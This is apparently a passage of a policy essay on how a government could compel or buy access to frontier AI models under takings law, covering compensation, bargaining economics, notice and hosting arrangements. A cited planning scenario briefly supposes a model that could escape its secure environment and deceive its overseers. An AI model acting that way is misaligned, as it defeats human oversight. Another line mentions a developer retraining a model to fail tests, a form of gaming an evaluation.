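Rudy (2021), in *"OK Google" Play the National Anthem*, found no case in which the American government had used eminent domain to seize technology or the intellectual property behind it. Rudy, a Marine Corps lawyer, thinks such a seizure would be constitutional if Congress authorised it, and he wants Congress to authorise it as a last resort. But he calls it a "one-shot weapon", because companies would move their intellectual property abroad after the first seizure.

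Courts have decided few cases on trade secrets since *Monsanto*. Musser found only one, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking them. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why this was a taking. One thought publication destroyed the property completely, which is a *per se* taking, while the other relied on the *Penn Central* factors.

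In March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish general information about their training data. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the law as a taking, but had not shown that it threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. The ruling gives some support to governments that want summaries, but little guidance on whether they can demand a model itself.

### Where the five kinds of access fall

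If an agency demands priority use and pays the published price, the developer has little basis for a takings claim. If the agency refused to pay, it would be appropriating the developer's computing time, and the developer would have a strong claim.

Classification matters most for evaluation access, because regulators want it routinely and without paying. If Congress required developers to register their most capable models and let officials test them before release, the requirement would resemble the pesticide law after 1978, and the inspection exception in *Cedar Point* would probably cover it. The tests would still have to match the danger. Testing whether a model can hack into power stations is closely connected to a decision about its release, but demanding the developer's training methods so that a government laboratory can copy them is not.

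*Horne* weakens the argument for free testing. The government defended the raisin rule as a condition of taking part in an orderly market, but the Court held that selling produce across state lines is not a benefit that officials can withhold until growers give up their rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would compare it to a pesticide. The pesticide comparison works well for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, but poorly for a chatbot that helps people write letters.

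If the government orders a single developer to give access, without any law on registration or release, it can't defend the order as a condition of a permit. The developer could argue that officials had taken a right to enter its systems. The government would answer that someone who sends prompts through an API doesn't enter anything. It could also cite *Cedar Point*, where the Court's majority distinguished farms from a shopping centre that welcomed 25,000 people a day, where the state could regulate how the owner treated visitors. A public API is quite like that centre, but a helpful-only model that the developer has never offered to customers is more like a farm. Courts have not settled whether a right to query a computer counts as a right to enter property. White-box access gives the developer an additional claim, because officials would learn trade secrets.

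Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. The government could use this defence by arguing that it needs access to avert a disaster, such as the attack on hospitals described earlier. The defence would be stronger for a few days of urgent testing than for permanent possession of the weights.

The answer is least clear when the government wants to remove usage restrictions, because it would not take any files or learn any secrets. The developer could argue that its right to exclude others includes forbidding certain uses, and that it had reason to expect the Pentagon to respect terms the Pentagon had accepted. The government could argue that it was only regulating how a company treats an existing customer. If a court applied the *Penn Central* factors, the developer's expectations would help its case, but the economic impact of deleting two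 clauses might be small.

Retraining mostly uses researchers' time, and an order to do work is not obviously a taking of property, but the computing time and the finished model are property. The takings claim becomes much stronger if the developer has to hand over the new model, as growers had to hand over part of their crop under the raisin rule.

Requiring a copy of the weights is the clearest taking of the five. The government would acquire the developer's most valuable secret for its own use, and no American statute has given developers notice that this could happen. Even if a court decided that copying a file was not a physical appropriation, all three *Penn Central* factors would favour the developer. Advance notice would help the government less here than with testing, because a law that required developers to hand over a copy before they could sell would look a lot like the raisin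 rule. None of this applies to a developer that has published its weights, since it no longer has a secret and the government can download the file.

The government also could not avoid payment by relabeling the demand, for example as a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* makes this argument about Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI companies as a "one-time 50 percent tax". A demand for model weights is clearly not a tax, although the boundary between a tax and a taking can be hard to find in other cases.

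Australia's constitution lets the federal parliament make laws for acquiring property "on just terms", and a company must show both that it lost something and that someone gained property. In 2012 tobacco companies failed to overturn a plain packaging law because the government had not acquired their logos, even though the companies could no longer use them. On that approach, taking a copy of the weights would probably be an acquisition, since the government would gain a working model, but a short test might not be. Australian surveillance law normally provides for payment of reasonable costs without profit. That could well be just terms for help with a test, but it would be hard to defend for the weights.

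### How courts would set a price

Just compensation normally means the market value of the property when the government takes it. The date matters for AI because a model's weights may lose most of their value within a year. Published prices make ordinary use of a model easy to value, but the weights of a leading closed model have no published price.

The most useful case on unusual property is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family's laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers who owned the business stayed on as manager. The family had no other plant, so it stopped serving its own customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, which came to $252,000, plus about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear.

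The Supreme Court approved both sums. The right measure for temporary use was the rent the laundry could probably have obtained from a willing tenant. The Court had already used rental value for business space the government took from General Motors that same year. It rejected the laundry's proposal to compare the property's sale value at the start and the end. If the value had not fallen, the owner would have received nothing for more than three years' use.

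Patent courts use a similar measure, the reasonable royalty, which is the fee a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on. It suits a model well, since the developer can keep using the model while the government does. If an agency took a copy of the weights for one year, a court could ask what a customer would have paid for a one-year licence with the same limits. But developers of closed models rarely sell such licences, so both sides' experts would largely be guessing. In *Kimball* the Court accepted that any such figure is a guess, "as well informed as possible", and allowed other evidence where a type of property is rarely sold, including its value to the owner as a sign of its value to someone else.

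The laundry also wanted payment for the customers it had lost. When the government takes a building, it normally owes nothing for lost business, because the owner can move and keep the customers. But the Army had taken over the whole operation, and the family had nowhere else to work. The Court held that the government must pay whatever temporary use of the customer base would have been worth to a buyer, and sent the case back to the trial court to work out the amount.

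A developer that gives officials an account, or even a copy of the weights, can keep serving its other customers. It would therefore struggle to claim compensation for lost business unless complying took so much computing power that it had to suspend its own service, or a leak gave its rivals the model. The company could also suffer badly if researchers resigned in protest or investors lost interest, but a court might well consider those losses too indirect to compensate.

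*Kimball* sets two other limits on compensation that matter for AI. First, the government doesn't pay for what the property is worth to the government, which removes much of the reward for holding out. In the hospital example, a court would not award the developer $50 million just because the agency was desperate. Second, the government pays only for value that could pass to a buyer, not for an owner's personal attachment to the property. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons has no market price, so a court that found a taking in February might have awarded the company very little.

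### One developer, several prices

Suppose a developer charges $4 for every million tokens a customer sends to its model and $20 for every million the model writes. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) An agency wants the model to read 10 billion tokens of network records and write 2 billion tokens of analysis. Reading would cost $40,000 (10,000 × $4) and writing would cost another $40,000 (2,000 × $20), for a total of $80,000.

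The table shows how the cost might change if the agency asked for something else. Apart from the $80,000, the figures are guesses meant to show the scale. They assume that the developer is worth $400 billion and that a tenth of that value depends on keeping the model secret.

| Demand | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Priority use | List price | $80,000 |
| Evaluation of a helpful-only version | The same usage, plus two engineers for 20 days at $3,000 a day each | $200,000 |
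| Use without contract restrictions | List price, with nothing for the developer's objection | $80,000 |
| A retrained model | The same usage, $3 million of computing, and ten researchers for 40 days at $4,000 a day each | $4.68 million |
| A copy of the weights for a year | A licence fee of $20 million, if there were no risk of a leak | $20 million |
| A copy that leaks to rivals | A tenth of the company's value | $40 billion |

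The last figure is 500,000 times the first, although the model is the same. No sensible seller would hand over the weights for $20 million if a leak could cost it $40 billion. If both sides expected a 1% chance of a leak, the seller would want another $400 million to cover the risk. If better security cut the chance to 0.1%, it would want only another $40 million. Guarding the copy better could therefore save an agency $360 million, enough to pay for a very secure building.

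A court might refuse to compensate a developer for a risk that nobody can measure. In *Kimball*, the Court made an award for damaged machinery, reasoning that an ordinary tenant would agree to pay for unusual damage without fixing the amount in advance. An agency could likewise pay the licence fee when it received the weights and promise to cover the loss if its copy leaked. The developer would then have to prove that the thief got the weights from the government and not from the developer's own servers, so the agreement should require separate access records for each copy. Congress would also have to accept a possible bill of $40 billion.

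Because these sums differ so much, a definite offer has to specify the access before anyone discusses the price. In *Kimball* the Court could use rental value because everyone knew from the start that the Army's use was temporary. An order for "access to the model" would leave a court to choose between an $80,000 account and a file worth at least 250 times as much. The offer also has to say whether contractors may use a copy, whether officials may alter it and when they must delete it, because each would affect a willing seller's price. It should also include a promise of secrecy, since *Monsanto* suggests that a developer could claim compensation if the government later broke it.

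Once the two sides have fixed those terms, they can leave the amount to an arbitrator. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* required a rival that wanted to rely on Monsanto's data to offer compensation. Either side could demand arbitration if they disagreed on the amount, and an owner that refused to take part lost its claim. Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI disclosure laws, partly because courts would then be less likely to strike them down. Losing the whole claim seems too harsh for access to a model, where billions may be at stake. A developer that ignored a definite offer could instead receive only the offered price, as long as the government stayed within the access it had described.

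## What delay costs, what negotiation gains and how secrets are kept

Making an offer before ordering access takes time. Supporters of ordering access first expect that time to be wasted, because a developer with a unique model can hold out and because talks warn it that an order may follow. Supporters of making an offer first expect an agreement to save more time in court than the talks take. Nobody has measured either effect with a frontier model, but economists have studied buyers who can force a sale, using laboratory experiments and city property records.

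### Holdout and the single seller

Economists usually defend eminent domain as a solution to holdout. In *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, Munch (1976) argued that some of what they call holdout is really monopoly.

Suppose a road needs forty plots, each worth $10,000 to its owner, and the whole site is worth $600,000 to the road authority. The authority could pay every owner $10,000 and still be $200,000 better off. But if several owners wait to settle last, hoping to get most of that $200,000, the authority may never build the road.

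If one person owns the only suitable site, that owner has no other sellers to outwait. The owner can charge a high price, but will get nothing by asking for more than the site is worth to the buyer. The sale should still happen, although the two sides may waste time and money arguing over the price.

A developer with the only suitable model is in the same position. In the hospital example, it might ask for $50 million but would be foolish to ask for more than the $100 million the agency expects to save. The usual economic argument for compulsion, that many sellers will block a worthwhile project, doesn't apply. A developer that refuses on principle, as Anthropic did in February, isn't holding out in either sense.

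Munch also points out that a buyer's alternatives get worse as the buyer commits itself. A road authority that has bought thirty plots can't easily switch to an equally good route, because it would have to start buying again. An agency that has built its systems around one model has a similar problem. Munch mentions option contracts as a way to keep sellers competing throughout the negotiations. Before it depended on any developer, an agency could likewise pay several of them for the right to emergency access at a fixed price.

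### Bargaining with a court in the background

When either side can take a dispute over price to court, each compares a settlement with the result it expects in court. In Munch's model, the buyer will pay up to the award it expects plus its extra cost of going to court. The seller will accept anything above the award it expects minus its own extra cost.

An agency and a developer can settle on compensation only if their combined savings from avoiding a hearing are at least as large as the gap between the awards they expect. Suppose the agency expects a tribunal to award the developer $200,000 for a month of testing, and a hearing would cost the agency $60,000 more than settling. The agency should be willing to pay up to $260,000. If the developer expects $280,000 and would also save $60,000 by settling, it should accept anything above $220,000, so they can settle at $240,000. But if the developer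 expects $400,000, it will want at least $340,000, and the talks will fail.

This suggests that agencies and developers will usually agree on the price of a test, which both can estimate. They are much less likely to agree on the price of model weights, because one side may expect $20 million and the other billions, and the legal fees saved by settling could not plausibly cover that difference.

Compulsion can also lead a government to take too much, because compensation at market value ignores what the property is worth to its owner. If a field would sell for $10,000 but is worth $30,000 to the family that farms it, a council might take it for a project that gains only $15,000. An agency could make the same mistake by demanding a helpful-only model when the ordinary one would be nearly adequate, because it wouldn't have to compensate the developer for its staff's resentment. Munch concluded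 that neither theory nor the available evidence proved eminent domain more efficient than the market.

### Students who could force a sale

In *Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter (2017) tested in a laboratory whether giving a buyer the power to force a sale reduces the gains lost in bargaining. Participants bargained over imaginary property. Together they lost 18.8% of the possible gains when the buyer couldn't force a sale and 19.4% when the buyer could, so compulsion didn't help overall. They lost only 10.1% when the buyer instead had a less valuable substitute available.

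In the experiment described in Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2016 working paper), each buyer needed a property from each of two sellers, and one alone was worthless to the buyer. Nobody knew exactly how much the others valued the properties. The buyer made private offers for up to five rounds, which the sellers could only accept or reject, and everyone lost 5% of their earnings each time a round ended without a deal. The 150 students took part in 45 negotiations under each set of rules.

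In the forced-sale version, if the seller rejected an offer, the buyer could force the sale. The two then spent points on a contest that represented a court case. Each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending, and the winner got a favourable price. In theory each should have spent five points, but the average was about 16.

The draft's totals differ slightly from the published ones, but it shows where the losses came from.

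| | No compulsion | Forced sale allowed | Weaker substitute available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of negotiation | 4.2 rounds | 1.4 rounds | 2.7 rounds |
| Gains lost through delay | 15.0% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Gains spent on the price contest | None | 13.7% | None |
| Cases in which a seller rejected an offer above the property's value to that seller | 22.6% | 4.3% | 6.7% |

Forced sales saved time, but the contest cost the participants slightly more than the shorter negotiations saved them. Much of the delay without compulsion came from buyers who offered too little. The researchers estimated the most profitable offer, and 60% of buyers' final offers were below it. That estimate assumes only one round of bargaining, so a buyer who started low and planned to raise the offer may have been acting reasonably. Still, the result supports the rule in American land law that an agency should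 offer its full estimate of the property's value at the start.

The near tie between bargaining and compulsion depends on the penalty the researchers set for delay. If the penalty for each failed round had been 10% instead of 5%, and everyone had behaved the same way, delay would have eliminated about 30% of the gains without compulsion and about 4% with it. Forced sales would then have been clearly better. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an agency should do in an emergency, when a day's delay may do serious harm.

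The result with the substitute is more relevant to AI. The substitute was worth only 80% as much to the buyer as the two original properties together, yet it reduced holdout about as much as the power to force a sale did. The numbers are small, with four cases of holdout in one version and two in the other. But if a competitor's slightly worse model would meet an agency's needs, the agency can probably get reasonable terms by being ready to buy that model instead. This wouldn't help an agency that needs to test one particular model.

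Kitchens and Roomets (2015), in *Dealing with eminent domain*, found that participants captured the possible gains whether or not the buyer could force a sale. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, describe that experiment. The buyer dealt with four sellers in turn, and everyone knew what the properties were worth and what earlier sellers had agreed to. In one version, any seller could walk away and cancel all the deals. In the other, the buyer could force a sale by paying a fixed court fee equal to a quarter of the possible gains. Total gains differed by only 1.5% between the two versions.

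An agency and a developer would know much less about each other than these participants did. The agency may not know how much computing a test needs, and the developer may not know how urgent the test is. The sellers in both experiments also couldn't suggest a different way to meet the buyer's need, and letting a developer do so may be the main benefit of making it an offer.

DeSantis and colleagues later tested a way to buy property without haggling. Each owner declared a price, paid a tax based on it, and had to sell to any buyer willing to pay that price. This more than doubled the gains from trade compared with ordinary bargaining, although owners overstated their prices more often than the theory predicted.

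A government could try something similar for testing. Each developer would declare a price for a standard month of tests and pay a yearly fee equal to that price multiplied by the chance that the government would request a test. If that chance were 10%, a developer that overstated its price by $100,000 would pay $10,000 more in fees and could expect to gain no more than $10,000, so it would have little reason to exaggerate. The method would be impractical for model weights, because a developer that valued their secrecy at $40 billion would owe $400 million a year even if the chance of a sale were only 1%.

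### What cities have paid

Munch also examined about 770 properties that Chicago acquired for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. She estimated their market value from sales of similar properties in comparable parts of the city. In the two projects whose records distinguished agreed purchases from court cases, Chicago paid an average of 1.45 times that estimate by agreement and 1.27 times in court.

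The averages combine very different results for different owners. A property worth $7,000 brought its owner about $5,000, while one worth $40,000 might bring two or three times its value. Munch attributes this to legal costs. Chicago used its own lawyers and at least two appraisers in every case, and it could deal with several cheap properties together. The owner of a small house couldn't afford the minimum hours of a lawyer, while the owner of a large building could hire better lawyers than the city had.

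On this evidence, a leading AI developer would probably do well in court against an agency with a few overworked lawyers, and a start-up would probably do badly. An agency might find it cheaper to settle slightly above market value than to fight. But the figures of 1.45 and 1.27 don't prove that settling cost Chicago more, because owners who settled may have owned different kinds of property from those who went to court.

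New York's settlements were less generous. Chang (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, used about 80,000 ordinary sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties that the city acquired by settlement between 1990 and 2002. More than half the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and fewer than a tenth received roughly market value. Payments ranged from less than half of market value to more than one and a half times it. Chang found nothing in the data that explained which owners did well, and blamed inaccurate appraisal methods.

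*An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang, 2011) found that the city's valuations of the properties it took were generally closer to market value than the court's awards. Every owner claimed more than market value, and the courts usually sided with the city. The study could value only 27 properties, so it is weak evidence that agencies make fair offers. But if appraisers make large errors even with thousands of comparable sales, courts can't be expected to value model weights accurately.

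### Threats against Bayer and General Motors

Two American cases involved a threat or an order against one manufacturer instead of many landowners. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government wanted a large stock of Cipro, an antibiotic that Bayer had patented. The health secretary threatened to override the patent, and Bayer soon agreed to a much lower price.

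The threat worked because other companies could make the drug. A government can't have another company copy a secret model, so it would need either a competitor's model or a power to demand the weights. Bayer objected only to the price, so a similar threat might get an agency cheaper testing, but the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand it considered dangerous.

In March 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act against General Motors because he thought talks over ventilators were taking too long. The company was already preparing to build them with the ventilator maker Ventec, so it's hard to say how much time the order saved. Officials and the company still had to agree on a contract afterwards. An order can similarly give the government priority use of a model when the developer is willing to supply it. But General Motors was making an existing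 design, so its case is a poor guide to forced retraining, where a few researchers would have to work out how to make the product.

### How quickly a model loses its lead

Every week of talks uses up some of a model's useful life. jhallard estimated that in early 2026 the leading American companies were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Ten working days, or two weeks, is about 7% of that lead. In jhallard's invented scenario, a model stays competitive for a quarter, and capable hobbyists may be running something better at home within a year. Two weeks is about 15% of that quarter.

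A loss of that size is annoying but seldom decisive for an agency that wants a good model for routine work. The agency can reduce the loss by asking for an agreement that covers whichever version is current. An order for one version would lose value at the same rate, and the developer would have less reason to offer the next version.

Delay can be much more dangerous when the agency is worried about what the model will do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose new model makes its AI research ten times faster. The company's tests suggest that the model may soon be able to escape its secure environment and deceive its overseers, but the company keeps using it for fear of losing to a competitor. At that speed, ten days of negotiation would allow a hundred days of ordinary research. The scenario is a planning exercise, not a forecast.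 If officials had good evidence of something like it, they should order access at once and settle payment later.

### The chance of agreement that makes an offer worthwhile

A simple calculation gives the chance of success an offer needs. Let *t* be the number of working days the offer stays open, *p* the chance that the developer agrees, and *S* the number of days of litigation and non-cooperation that an agreement would avoid. On average the offer saves *p* × *S* days and costs *t* days, so it saves time when

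*p* > *t* / *S*.

If the offer lasts 10 days and an agreement avoids 45 days of delay, the offer saves time on average only if the chance of agreement exceeds about 22%. At a 50% chance, the agency would avoid an average of 22.5 days of delay, or 12.5 days after subtracting the 10 spent waiting.

The assumed 45 days are plausible. In jhallard's scenario, a company takes twice as long as usual to retrain a model under compulsion, because its staff stop working late and put everything in writing, so a 40-day job would take 80 days. Litigation could take longer. Judge Lin's final ruling in the Anthropic case came 22 weeks, or about 110 working days, after her first order. If a court suspended an access order for that long, a 10-day offer would need only a 9% chance of success to be worth making.

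Officials can reduce the delay an offer causes by drafting the order during the talks. Suppose the draft takes seven days whether or not they negotiate. If they start on the day they send a 10-day offer, the talks delay the order by only three days, and the necessary chance falls from 22% to 7%. If the draft takes ten days or more, the talks cause no delay. The agency may waste some lawyers' time on an order it never issues, but that loss is small.

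| Situation | Days lost to talks | Days an agreement saves | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is ready at the start | 10 | 45 | 22% |
| Officials draft it in seven days during the talks | 3 | 45 | 7% |
| A court would suspend the order for 110 days | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| The order gives immediate access, but only half as useful for 45 days | 10 | 22.5 | 44% |
| Each day of talks does three times the harm of a later day | 30 | 45 | 67% |

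The fourth row matters because a lawsuit doesn't always stop access. For example, a company has to obey a rated order while it seeks an exception. If an agency gets access on the first day but the engineers help as little as possible, an agreement saves fewer useful days than the length of the dispute suggests. In the last row, the harm comes early, as it might while attackers are breaking into hospitals, so the agency should make a very short offer or none.

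A quick refusal also reduces the delay caused by offering to negotiate. If a developer that won't agree says so on day 2, and one that will agree takes all 10 days, the chance of agreement needed to justify talks falls from the first row's 22% to about 5%. An agency should therefore ask early whether any agreement is possible, and stop when the answer is plainly no. The ordinary track in the illustrative procedure allows up to 18 days of talks, which would need a 40% chance of agreement if the order were ready at the start, so officials should use all of those days only when the developer is making serious proposals.

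Officials can only guess how likely a developer is to agree. In the laboratory studies of land purchase that DeSantis and colleagues reviewed, buyers without eminent domain failed to assemble the land 9.8% of the time on average, and 59.4% of the time in one case. Developers have repeatedly agreed to government testing since 2024, so an offer to test a model probably has well over a 22% chance of success. Talks over the Pentagon's demand lasted nearly twelve weeks before the ultimatum and ended without a deal. An offer to buy the weights may have little chance of success at any price a government could pay. The calculation leaves out a good reason to negotiate anyway, which is that the developer can propose a safer way to meet the need before the government makes a copy that nobody can take back.

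### What notice gives away

When officials make an offer, the developer learns what they want to examine. A dishonest developer could use the delay to retrain the model so that it fails the relevant tests, delete an embarrassing version or move the weights to another country. A developer might also publish the weights to make an order pointless, though that would give away its own secret.

A government can prevent some of this by sending a preservation order with the offer. The developer would have to keep an unaltered copy of the named model until the talks ended, but could go on selling and improving its other copies. On the first day, it would also give a judge a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When testing began, officials could use the fingerprint to check that they had the same file. The developer might have fingerprinted the wrong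 model, so officials should also compare the preserved model's answers with those of the version in use.

This is a mild form of compulsion, since it costs the developer little more than storage and reveals nothing about the model. Courts commonly expect companies to keep documents once a lawsuit is likely. An order not to move the weights abroad would be more burdensome, since a developer may run its service from several countries. Officials should ask for one only if they have a specific reason to expect the move.

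Sometimes the government also has a secret to protect. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has stolen a model and plans to use it against a particular power station. If the government explained this in a written offer, it would reveal what the agency knows and perhaps how it found out. But if it cited only "national security", the developer would not know enough to suggest narrower access.

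The agency could divide the offer into unclassified and classified parts. The unclassified part would state the access sought, its duration, the security conditions, the price and the general subject, such as attacks on industrial equipment. The classified part would explain the threat to a few people at the company with security clearances. Neither part needs to include the test questions, which could help a developer train the model to pass.

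A company needs cleared negotiators before negotiations begin. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, far longer than any negotiation over access should last. The negotiators also need authority to accept an offer within limits the board has already set, because they can't explain the secret part to uncleared directors. A small company with no cleared staff could choose a cleared lawyer from a list kept by the court. The lawyer could test the government's reasons but might struggle to judge an engineering proposal without talking to the engineers.

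Keeping the need secret also makes bargaining harder. In Munch's model, talks fail when the two sides expect very different results in court, and a developer that knows nothing about the threat is more likely to wrongly predict how a judge will see it. Agencies may also hide their urgency for fear of a higher price, though they have less reason to if courts follow *Kimball* and disregard the property's special value to the government.

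Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government place auditors inside companies whose systems affect national security, like the inspectors who work permanently at nuclear plants, and run regular emergency drills. Both measures would make hurried secret talks less common. A resident auditor would already know which models exist and whom to call. An agency and a developer could use a drill to find out whether a two-day offer is realistic before they need one during an attack.

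### Where the model runs during access

An agency can query the model on the developer's servers, use it on isolated machines in the developer's building, or receive a copy for its own network, and each arrangement protects different secrets.

| Arrangement | Risk to the developer's secrets | Risk to the government's secrets | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted on the developer's servers | Someone may steal an official's login, but the weights stay put | The developer may see the questions and answers | The developer closes the account |
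| Isolated machines on the developer's premises | The developer makes another copy, but keeps it in its own building | Staff may see who visits and what equipment they bring | Officials leave and the developer wipes the machines |
| Transfer to a government network | Thieves have another site to attack | The developer need not see anything | The developer relies on officials to delete the copy |

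Hosted access is usually best for routine testing, because the questions are rarely very secret and the developer can watch for misuse. It is a poor choice when the questions would help an enemy. An agency that asked a hosted model to find weaknesses in a named power station would leave a record of its concern, and possibly a list of the weaknesses, on a private company's servers.

Isolated machines are better than an API account for sensitive government work. Officials can bring data on an encrypted drive, run the model without an outside connection and take the results away. The developer can check that nobody leaves with the weights, and the officials can check that no record of their questions remains. This takes longer to arrange than an API account because both sides have to search equipment and supervise the wiping of drives. A developer could keep a room of these machines ready and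 rent it to several agencies.

Transferring a copy of the model to the government makes sense mainly when officials must be able to use it without the developer, for instance on a military network during a war. The extra copy raises the risk of theft even if officials guard it as carefully as the developer guards the original. If each site has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is almost 2% with two sites and nearly 6% with six, such as the developer and five agencies.

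Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft of the weights could seriously weaken the government's response to an AI emergency. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, officials can ask the company to block a dangerous use or switch the model off, but neither officials nor the company can switch off a stolen copy. An agency that demands the weights of a model it thinks is dangerous may therefore make the danger harder to control.
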